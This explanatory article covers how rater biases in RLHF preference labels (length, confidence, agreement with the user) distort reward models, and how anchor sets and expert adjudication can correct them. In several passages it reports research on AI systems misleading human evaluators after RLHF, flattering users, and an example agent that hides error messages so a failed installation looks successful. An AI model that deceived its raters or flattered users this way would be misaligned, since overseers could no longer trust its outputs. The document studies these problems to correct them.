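# Anchor sets and expert adjudication for correcting biased preference labels

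## What are biased preference labels and anchor sets?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. Developers of AI assistants collect many such labels because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use the labels to train a language model to give answers that people prefer, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF improves the model only to the extent that raters prefer the better answer. Raters make mistakes, and some of their mistakes consistently favor one kind of answer, such as the longer or more confident one.

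An anchor set is a small set of comparisons that have both correct labels and the raters' labels. An analyst can compare the two kinds of label to estimate how the raters err, and then adjust the much larger set of unchecked labels.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers and a choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated answers from many chatbots. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone, and the label records only the choice, not the reason for it.

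To turn many such choices into a training signal, developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater chooses A. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If A leads by 1, raters should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%.

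Nobody observes the rewards directly, so the developer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labels. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences in reward are identifiable (determined by the data), since adding the same constant to both scores leaves every probability unchanged. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

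*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not claim that human values are literally single numbers. Because r is fitted to best account for the raters' choices, it also picks up their biases. If raters favor length for its own sake, a well-fitted r will also score longer responses higher.

### Random error and systematic bias

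Random error has no consistent direction. For example, a tired rater may misread an answer or click the wrong button. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who is sometimes fully committed to the task and sometimes labels at random. If the random labels are coin flips, they pull every preference rate towards 50% but favour neither answer, so with enough labels the better answer still gets the majority.

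Systematic bias shifts labels in the same direction on the same kind of comparison. It does not average out, so collecting more labels from raters who share the bias makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

The most familiar example is a bias toward longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people, who had first reported how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and helpfulness. The survey didn't ask about length, yet among answers to the same prompt, features such as length and formatting were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the surveyed attributes. This alone does not prove that the ratings were wrong, because a longer answer may be more complete. The clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) provide stronger evidence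 of error, since winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, often without being better on the qualities that matter for safety.

Annotators can miss factual errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own annotations showed fewer.

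Raters also favour answers that agree with the user, which contributes to sycophancy in the resulting models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found in existing preference data that an answer matching the user's views was more likely to be preferred. Later experiments with live users support this finding. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternatives. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of one assistant that differed only in their instructions. On a benchmark that repeatedly challenges a model's answers, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, while the default version, which had no special instructions, scored 59.6%. Users found the more accurate version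 less respectful and less satisfying, but they did not rate the versions told to flatter significantly higher than the default.

The reason raters favour agreement is less certain. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that an agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or that the rater may share the user's misconception. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels that consistently favour agreement lead to a higher reward for agreement. The researchers tested public reward models on prompts containing a user's mistaken belief. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than corrections did. On those prompts, when the highest-scoring of many candidate answers was picked, it endorsed the mistake more often as the number of candidates grew.

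Reward models can also exaggerate a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to amplify one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Across the resulting pairs of answers, these features had a mild negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive correlation with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

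### A running example

Suppose that raters compare pairs made up of a longer and a shorter answer, and that the longer one is truly better in half of the pairs. Raters choose the longer answer in 90% of the pairs where it is better. They also choose it in 40% of the pairs where it is worse. For 1,000 pairs the counts are these:

| | Raters choose the longer | Raters choose the shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
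| Longer answer truly better | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Shorter answer truly better | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| All pairs | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time, while perfect judges would choose it 50% of the time. The raters' flip rates (the probabilities of reversing the correct label) are 10% when the longer answer is better and 40% when the shorter one is.

These raters are right in 750 pairs out of 1,000. Another group could be right just as often with no bias if it erred in 25% of the pairs where the longer answer is better and 25% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better. That group would choose the longer answer 375 + 125 = 500 times, which is the correct number. An analyst therefore cannot tell from overall accuracy alone whether the errors favor one kind of answer.

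A reward model trained on biased labels learns their bias. Suppose a reward model can see only which answer is longer, and labelers choose the longer answer 65% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model fits these labels by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. With correct labels, the difference would be zero. A language model trained against the biased score would gain reward by padding its answers.

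These numbers are invented, but practising lawyers have shown a similar pattern. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, which lawyers then compared in pairs. The document meant to be better was nearly always longer. The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 of their earlier comparisons, keeping the document written to the highest standard but regenerating the weaker one to be longer than it. The lawyers had originally chosen the higher-standard document 70.3% of the time, but they chose it 43.7% of the time when it was the shorter one.

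In the running example, the corresponding figures are 90% when the better answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter. Yang and colleagues use a simple model in which length helps the better document when it is longer and hurts it by the same amount when it is shorter. Under this model, half of the drop is associated with length, which is 13.3 percentage points for the lawyers (95% interval 5.7 to 20.5) and 15 points for the invented raters. The lawyers' figure doesn't isolate bias, because longer legal documents may contain more useful analysis and the regenerated rivals may have improved in substance as they grew.

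### What an anchor set adds

The same ambiguity affects ordinary training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, human annotators chose the formatted answer 65.5% of the time, almost the same rate as in the running example. The annotators may favor bullet points, or the formatted answers may really have been better about two times in three, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

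An anchor set is a group of items that each have both the raters' label and a verified label, so that an analyst can compare the two, treating the verified label as correct. Verified labels have three main sources. In expert adjudication, specialists judge the comparison and settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. An outcome check tests the answers against a result, for instance by running a program, checking a proof or waiting to see whether a predicted event happens. Researchers can also build a pair in which they already know the better answer, for instance by inserting an error into one of two identical texts.

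Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples per error type. These were in effect an early anchor set, though for judgments about errors rather than comparisons, and the researchers conceded that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly uses a "gold" set of human labels to guide the labelling of a larger "silver" set. Its ordinary raters are language models, and the gold examples go into their prompts as guidance rather than being used to measure and correct the raters' bias.

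To correct labels with an anchor set, the analyst first estimates the raters' bias. In the running example, the analyst sorts the anchors by their verified labels and counts how often the raters chose the longer answer in each group, which should give rates near 90% and 40%. The analyst then uses the estimate to correct the labels outside the anchor set, so that the measured preference for longer answers moves from 65% back towards 50%, or so that the reward model no longer scores answers higher just for being longer.

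The correction depends on three conditions. First, there must be enough anchors. With only 20 in which the shorter answer is better, the expected number of mistaken choices is 8, but chance could easily make it 5 or 11. Second, the anchors must represent the comparisons being corrected. For example, padding might rarely fool raters on short factual questions but often fool them on essays, so anchors drawn from the factual questions would understate the bias elsewhere. Third, the verified labels must be free of the bias. If the experts also favor longer answers, they will mark some of the raters' mistakes as correct, and the estimated bias will be too small no matter how many anchors are used.

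### What "correct" can mean

Some comparisons have a factually correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used question-answering and programming tasks of this kind, and gave people only a few minutes, three to ten in their examples, to judge whether a model's output was right. Because they knew the correct answers, they could detect an effect that the judgments alone would not have revealed. After RLHF the model was no better at the tasks, but people's false positive rate, the rate at which they accepted wrong outputs, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

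Many comparisons have no such fact behind them. For example, no test establishes which of two contract summaries is more useful to a client. Here "correct" means the judgment a person would make with full information and enough time, after reading both summaries to the end and checking them against the contract. Nobody has quite that much information or time, so an expert's verdict only approximates this standard, and reasonable experts can dispute it in a way that they cannot dispute a failed program test. The lawyers who preferred longer documents might have changed their minds after a careful reading if they had taken length as a sign of effort. But if they valued the additional analysis, a careful reading would not have changed their minds, and their choices were not mistakes.

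Whether a label is biased also depends on what it is meant to measure. The users in Naveed and Fain's experiments rated their own satisfaction, which they can judge better than anyone else. Their ratings mislead only when a developer treats them as a measure of accuracy. An analyst therefore has to decide what the preference labels should measure before collecting any anchors, because labels verified for accuracy would often differ from labels verified for satisfaction.

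## Why can more labels from the same raters not reveal their bias?

Collecting more labels from the same raters gives a more precise estimate of what they choose, but it doesn't show whether their choices are right. In the running example, raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time. A sample of 1,000 labels estimates that rate to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 to within about 0.3.

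### The identifiability argument

Suppose that every answer has a true reward r, and that raters add a bias b to it, such as a bonus for length. Under the Bradley-Terry model they choose between two answers with probability

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)])

An analyst who sees only the labels cannot separate r from b. The argument has four steps:

1. The formula contains r and b only through their sum. Call the sum t.
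2. Now imagine different raters who have no bias at all, in a world where the true reward is t. Their choices also depend on t alone, so every pair of answers has the same choice probability as before.
3. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Since each label is equally probable in both worlds, so is the dataset, whether it contains a hundred labels or a hundred million.
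4. Data favour one explanation over another only by being more probable under it. These labels never do that, so an analyst who began by thinking bias twice as likely as no bias will still think so after reading every label.

The same reasoning applies to every way of dividing t between reward and bias. In the running example, longer answers get a total advantage of 0.62, and all, half, or none of it could be bias.

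Comparing different groups of raters shows how much their biases differ, but not how large each bias is. Suppose one group adds 0.9 to the score of longer answers and another adds 0.3. Their labels reveal the difference of 0.6. But an analyst who assumed biases of 0.6 and 0, and a true reward 0.3 higher for longer answers, would predict exactly the same labels.

The flip rates from the running example have the same ambiguity. Each row of this table gives an explanation of the 65%:

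| Explanation | Longer answer truly better | Flip rate when the longer is better | Flip rate when the shorter is better | Raters choose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased raters | 50% | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| Perfect raters | 65% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Careless raters | 75% | 20% | 20% | 65% |

With one label per pair, the three explanations cannot be told apart. Several labels per pair could expose the careless raters, whose random slips would make them disagree with each other. But the extra labels would not distinguish biased raters from perfect ones if the biased raters all made the same mistakes.

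### What one verified label adds

A verified label depends only on r if the verifier does not share the raters' bias. The explanations therefore predict different verified labels.

Someone can distinguish biased, careless and perfect raters by establishing which answer is really better in pairs where the rater chose the longer one. If the raters are biased as in the table, the shorter answer is better in 200 of every 650 such pairs, or 31%. If they are careless, it is better in 50 of every 650, or 8%. If they are perfect, it is never better.

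If the verified label favours the shorter answer, the raters can't be perfect, and this result is four times as probable with biased raters as with careless ones. An analyst who started by giving all three explanations equal weight should then assign 80% probability to biased raters and 20% to careless ones. A verified label for the longer answer would be weaker evidence, since it is possible under all three explanations. It would lower the probability of biased raters from 33% to about 26%.

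One verified label can change the odds between explanations that fit the raters' own labels equally well, but it covers only one pair and is far from enough to measure the bias. To estimate the bias on other pairs, the analyst needs a formula for how the bias depends on features such as length, fitted to the whole anchor set.

### Is it enough to know where the raters are biased?

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, claims to prove that a list of the prompts on which raters are unreliable, even without the correct answers, greatly reduces the number of samples an analyst needs. In his setting, feedback is biased on a fraction α of contexts, with strength ε, and two candidate reward functions differ only on those contexts. He states that without such a list, any algorithm needs exponentially many samples, exp(nαε²), to tell the two apart, but that with a "calibration oracle"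 that identifies where feedback is unreliable, on the order of 1/(αε²) queries are enough.

The proof does not support the exponential claim. What Gaikwad derives is a minimum probability of picking the wrong reward function after Q queries:

error ≥ ½ · exp(−8αQε²)

The exponent is negative, so the bound shrinks as queries accumulate. If biased contexts make up 1% of the total (α = 0.01) and the bias is 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1), the bound is 50% with no queries, the same as guessing. It falls to 18% after 1,250 queries and below 0.02% after 10,000. So the bound requires a learner to make on the order of 1/(αε²) queries, which is 10,000 here. Gaikwad's figure for a learner with the oracle is of the same order, so he has not shown an exponential gap between the two.

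A more basic problem concerns the direction of the bias. In the construction behind the lower bound, raters on the biased contexts choose the better answer with probability ½ − ε, or 40% with these numbers, so their majority is wrong. A more general way to write such feedback is

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + w · s · ε

Here w is +1 if A is the better answer and −1 if B is. The sign s is +1 if raters lean towards the better answer and −1 if they lean away from it. Reversing both w and s leaves their product unchanged, so the labels don't change either. If raters choose A 40% of the time, either A is better and most of their labels are wrong, or B is better and most are right.

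Gaikwad's oracle returns 1 for a biased context and 0 for any other, but it does not return s. A learner who already knows that raters lean the wrong way on every flagged context can reverse their majority, but the flag alone does not give the direction of the bias. In the proof that the oracle suffices, the learner follows the majority on flagged contexts, which works only because the proof assumes that the bias there is too weak to overturn the majority. Under the feedback defined for the lower bound, the same learner would grow more confident of the wrong answer with every query.

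Gaikwad posted a third version in September 2025. Its abstract repeats the exponential claim and still describes an oracle that identifies only where feedback is unreliable, so the revision resolves neither difficulty. Knowing where feedback is unreliable would still help someone who can also buy verified labels. If raters are biased on 1% of prompts and the prompts to verify are chosen at random, 99 in every 100 verified labels go to prompts where the raters are not biased.

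### Why agreement between raters does not settle it

The best-known method for finding unreliable raters without correct answers comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979 as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They applied it to anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients and sometimes disagreed. For preference labels, it works like this:

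1. Guess the correct label of each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's flip rates from them.
3. Use the flip rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. The guesses are probabilities, so a pair can be, say, 90% likely to have a better longer answer.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The method assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the correct label. If so, raters who agree more often than expected from how often each gives each label can only be responding to the correct label. With at least three raters who are better than chance, their pattern of agreement is then generally enough to recover every rater's flip rates.

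A bias that raters share breaks the assumption. Suppose five raters are all misled by the same padded answers, so they share the mistakes in the running example. Each also misclicks independently on 5% of pairs. The raters' common opinion favours the longer answer 65% of the time, and only the misclicks make them disagree. The Dawid-Skene model fits these labels perfectly by treating the common opinion as the truth. It estimates that every rater has a 5% flip rate whichever answer is better. Their real flip rates are 14% when the longer answer is better and 41% when the shorter one is.

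When all five raters choose the longer answer, the method reports near certainty that it is better, but it is better in only 69% of those pairs. Adding more raters with the same bias would raise the reported confidence without changing the 69%.

Dawid-Skene would also be wrong about a sixth rater who is never swayed by length and never misclicks. This rater disagrees with the common opinion in 31% of the pairs where that opinion favours the longer answer and in 14% of the pairs where it favours the shorter one. The method would treat these disagreements as the rater's flip rates and so rank the only accurate rater as the least reliable. It is still useful for finding raters who click carelessly or misunderstand the instructions, because their errors differ from everyone else's.

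### More sources of feedback

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit on what additional sources can achieve. The paper considers a system that learns over K rounds. In each round the system produces an output, and M sources, which may be annotators, experts or other models, compare it with an output from a fixed reference system. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge by a total of at most ω over all the rounds. The paper measures regret, defined as the accumulated shortfall in the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the system's output to the reference.

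They prove that for any learning algorithm there is some permitted pattern of departures that causes regret of at least about

max(√(K/M), ω)

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The term √(K/M) comes from random error and falls as sources are added. The term ω comes from the departures and does not depend on M.

With 10,000 rounds, for instance, going from 1 source to 100 lowers the random-error term from 100 to 10. But if every source is off by 3 percentage points in every round, ω is 300 and the bound stays at about 300 however many sources there are. This is a worst case, and departures that cancel between sources would do less harm, but a length bias that all the sources share would not cancel.

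Treating the labels as unbiased can be worse still. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard method that pools all labels, and allows only for random error, has regret of about ω√K. With 10,000 rounds and an ω of only 10, that is about 1,000, compared with a lower bound of about 100 for a single source. The bias enters the pooled estimate, and the method keeps acting on that estimate because it understates the estimate's error. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where its estimates are uncertain, and its regret grows only as √(K/M) + ω. This limits the damage from bias but does not identify the bias's direction.

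### How a reward model absorbs the error

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace how even a small bias in the labels carries through training. Their example is a bias they suspect but have not measured. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

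If a fraction f of labels come from raters in that state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the average probability rises by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, a preference that should be 50% becomes 53%. A reward model that fits this rate exactly scores the validating answer higher by log(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12.

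Training against the reward model can then enlarge the effect. The size of the increase depends on the strength of the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call λ. At the theoretical optimum, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the validating answer over its rival by exp(0.12 / λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Correlation between raters leaves the average shift at 3 points but makes estimates of the average less precise. Raters often work for the same contractor under the same conditions. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels carry only as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. The number of labels therefore overstates how much the analyst knows.

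Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for preferences that drift during a session or after distressing prompts. After accounting for changes in the prompts and instructions, an analyst could treat such drift as evidence that raters' state affects their choices, but not as evidence of whether the earlier or later choices were mistaken. Raters moved by a distressing conversation might be overvaluing comfort, or they might have noticed a need for it that they had missed before.

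In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted an irrelevant feature to test whether a better training method would ignore it. They trained a language model so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its good answers tended to include the word "AI" and its poor ones did not. An AI judge stood in for human raters and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had otherwise similar content, the judge preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the word appeared only in the preferred answer in 41% of the resulting training pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%.

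The researchers trained three kinds of reward model that other groups had designed to resist misleading features. All three scored answers containing the word "AI" higher than answers without it. When they trained the language model against these rewards, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100% with one of the reward models. With the other two, the share peaked at 59% and 67%, but the answers also improved less in quality.

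This experiment did not test rater bias, since the judge's labels were right about quality, but it involved a similar obstacle. When two features nearly always occur together in the preferred answer, the labels contain little information about which one led to the preference, so a better way of fitting the same labels can do little to separate them.

### Assumptions that can stand in for anchors

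An analyst without verified labels can still separate r from b by assuming something about one of them, but the result is only as accurate as that assumption.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (ICLR 2025), correct a finished reward model for length without any new labels. They treat the model's score as the true reward plus a bias that depends on length, and assume that true quality does not vary systematically with length. Any trend in the average score with length must then be bias. They estimate this trend with a locally weighted regression, which fits a smooth curve by averaging over answers of similar length. They then subtract the estimated bias from every score.

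In the running example, this correctly reduces the 0.62 advantage of longer answers to zero, because the longer answer is truly better in half of the pairs. But suppose the raters are perfect and the longer answer is better in 65% of the pairs. The average scores would look the same, so the method would subtract the same 0.62 and erase a real difference in quality. If 0.30 of the advantage were real and 0.32 were bias, the corrected model would undervalue longer answers by 0.30, an error almost as large as the original bias.

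Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 reward models and found an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better one is known. These known answers served as an anchor set and showed that the subtraction removed more error than it introduced on those pairs. The result may not hold for the legal documents discussed earlier, where longer answers may contain useful analysis. An analyst can check the assumption in a new domain by verifying which answer is better in a sample of pairs and counting how often it is the longer one.

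In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what an AI system did. These raters cannot judge the actual outcome, so the researchers assume they judge the outcome they expect, given what they saw. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses each answer's average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater believes each outcome is.

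Suppose two AI agents try to install a program. Agent A fails but hides the error messages, and a rater who sees the clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the program works. Agent B succeeds but leaves a harmless warning on the screen, and the rater thinks there is a 60% chance that B's program works. Let d be how much more the rater values a working program than a broken one. The rater's expected reward is higher for A by (0.9 − 0.6) × d, or 0.3d. If d is 2, the rater chooses A about 65% of the time.

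An analyst who takes the labels at face value concludes that a failed installation with hidden errors is better than a successful one with a warning. An analyst who knows the raters' beliefs can divide the measured difference of 0.6 by 0.3 to recover the correct value of d, which is 2, and so avoid being misled about what the raters want by their mistake about the outcome.

If the analyst is wrong about what the rater believed, the calculation can give d the wrong sign. Suppose the analyst thinks the rater recognized that the clean log was misleading and gave A's program only a 20% chance of working. The formula becomes (0.2 − 0.6) × d, or −0.4d, so a difference of 0.6 implies d = −1.5. The analyst would conclude that raters prefer broken programs. That mistake is easy to notice, but for a less obvious quality, such as how much caution a user wants, the analyst could mistake a reversed sign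 for a real finding about raters' preferences. The labels for this pair fit the false account and the true one equally well. Comparisons with other logs might expose the error, because one value of d would have to explain all of them.

Lang and colleagues prove that knowing the raters' beliefs exactly may still leave some rewards undetermined. If raters can never tell two outcomes apart from what they see, and always consider both equally likely, then only the sum of the two rewards affects their choices, so raising one reward and lowering the other by the same amount changes no label.

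Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, relax the need for an exact account by proposing a model flexible enough to cover the raters' actual beliefs, so the analyst doesn't have to know which beliefs those are. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. This approach still assumes that the model covers what raters believe. Making the model more flexible makes that assumption easier to satisfy, but it also lets more combinations of beliefs and values fit the same labels, which brings back the ambiguity between r and b.

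## Where do the correct labels in an anchor set come from?

An analyst who does not want to assume how the raters are biased needs verified labels. These can come from expert adjudication, outcome checks or constructed pairs, which differ in cost and in the kind of error they leave in the labels.

### Expert adjudication

A careful adjudication procedure for preference labels has four steps:

1. Two or more experts read the prompt and both answers, in random order, and each independently records which answer is better.
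2. The experts see neither the raters' labels nor the names of the models that wrote the answers.
3. Each expert writes down a reason, and may mark the answers as equally good or the pair as undecidable.
4. Where the experts differ, they discuss the pair until they agree, or a third expert decides.

The raters' labels are hidden from the experts, who may defer to them otherwise. Suppose experts who see the labels defer in one of every five cases where they would have disagreed with the rater. In the running example, 50 of the raters' 250 mistakes would then be counted as correct. The estimated flip rates would be 7.5% and 34% instead of 10% and 40%, and the longer answer would appear to be truly better in 53% of the pairs instead of 50%.

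Irrelevant features of the answers are harder to hide. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI models' work with that of other professionals in the same occupation. They removed model names from the files but did not alter the style or content, so the graders may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Length is even harder to hide, because the expert has to read the whole answer. Analysts can partly check for its influence by reading the experts' written reasons. An expert who writes only "more thorough" may have responded to length, while one who names a missing contract clause has responded to content.

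Experts can mark a pair of answers "undecidable", which keeps random labels out of the anchor set. Suppose they instead had to choose at random whenever two answers were equally good. If raters always picked the longer answer in these pairs, about half of their choices would be counted as mistakes, even though none of them were.

Adjudication takes a lot of time. In GDPval, a single comparison took over an hour on average, because the tasks involve documents and spreadsheets that take a professional about seven hours to produce. At that pace, three independent judgments on each of 300 comparisons would take more than 900 hours, before any discussion. Short chatbot answers are quicker to read, but checking their claims can still take much longer than the few minutes an ordinary rater spends.

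### Majority vote or discussion

Experts who disagree can settle on a label by voting or by discussion. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods in medicine in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists first worked alone, grading photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a five-level scale. They then reviewed each image on which they had differed, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion graded the same images separately.

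The table compares each set of grades with the specialists' consensus on 1,813 images.

| Source of the grade | Share of moderate or worse cases caught | Share of other images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Individual retina specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |

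The consensus found moderate or worse disease in 210 images. The specialists' majority vote had missed 25 of them, or 11.9%, and in 22 of those 25 the majority had seen no retinopathy. The vote wrongly found moderate or worse disease in only 10 of the other 1,603 images. So the experts had a systematic bias towards missing disease. Voting roughly halved the individual specialists' rate of missed cases but did not remove this bias.

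Discussion can correct an error that a vote would keep, because a specialist who has noticed a tiny lesion can point it out to two colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted her. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus and gave a likely reason for each. The reviewer attributed 69 of the differences to overlooked microaneurysms, which are small bulges in blood vessels, and the ophthalmologists had graded 63 of those images too low. The reviewer attributed another 39 to confusion over artifacts, such as dust on the lens, and the ophthalmologists had graded 33 of those too high. Whether an expert errs too high or too low can therefore depend on the features of the item, as it can for a rater.

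The specialists also found that they had been applying different rules. For a related condition, some had counted deposits within a wider area of the retina than others. The published definitions were also unclear in places, such as whether an image with many hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many disagreements disappeared once the three specialists agreed on more precise definitions. Experts who compare AI answers will probably have the same problem, for example over whether an unrequested warning counts for or against an answer. It makes sense to settle such rules on practice pairs first, so that all the labels in the anchor set follow the same standard.

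The consensus is also an imperfect standard. The specialists helped to make it, so judging their individual grades against it may make them look more accurate than they were. They reviewed only the images they had disagreed on, so if all three independently made the same mistake, it was not corrected.

Krause and colleagues adjudicated a further 3,737 images for developing their grading algorithm, about 0.22% of the number they used for training. They trained the algorithm on unadjudicated grades and used the adjudicated set to choose settings such as image resolution. They credit this set with much of the algorithm's improvement, but they also added training data and changed the architecture, so the study does not isolate its effect. It does show that better labels can make the benefit of a setting easier to detect. The researchers measured how well the algorithm separated eyes with any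 retinopathy from healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Higher resolution raised this score from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the consensus, but by less than 1% when judged against the specialists' majority vote.

### How often experts agree about AI answers

In GDPval, agreement between two graders who judged the same piece of work averaged 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgment as 1 for the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so a tie and a clear preference count as half an agreement. Graders who chose at random and never declared a tie would average 50%.

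This figure gives a rough idea of how accurate one expert is. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, no grader declares a tie, and all graders have the same accuracy a and make independent mistakes. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708

The solution above one half is a ≈ 0.82, so a single expert would be wrong on about 18% of pairs. A majority vote of three such experts would be wrong on about 8%. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy. If they disagree because they want different things from a document, there is no single accuracy to estimate.

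Experts agreed most about the work of the less capable models, which was easier to tell from a professional's. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so experts may agree less about the work of newer ones.

Physicians also disagree with one another. For HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, physicians judged whether an AI answer met a stated criterion, such as referring an emergency to a doctor. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians had graded the answer, so any disagreement was a tie. Turning a tie into a verified label would have required a third judgment or a discussion.

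Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of this disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information had a larger effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They disagreed in only 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself was unsettled. Experts can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open question if they know enough about the patient. An analyst could therefore reduce disagreement by giving experts the missing context or by leaving underspecified prompts out of the anchor set. The reduction may be small, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

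Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of physicians graded answers from 23 model runs to 250 Chinese medical cases. The measure of agreement gives equal weight to criteria that an answer met and criteria that it failed. Agreement fell below 0.6 in 5.3 to 6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, and in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A single average for the whole anchor set would hide such differences.

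Experts may also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice, at different times. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from physicians' own inconsistency. Giving experts a few of the same pairs again, without telling them, would measure this directly.

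### Outcome checks

Outcome checks, such as program tests and known solutions to mathematics problems, take little work per answer once somebody has prepared them, and an answer's length or confidence does not affect the result.

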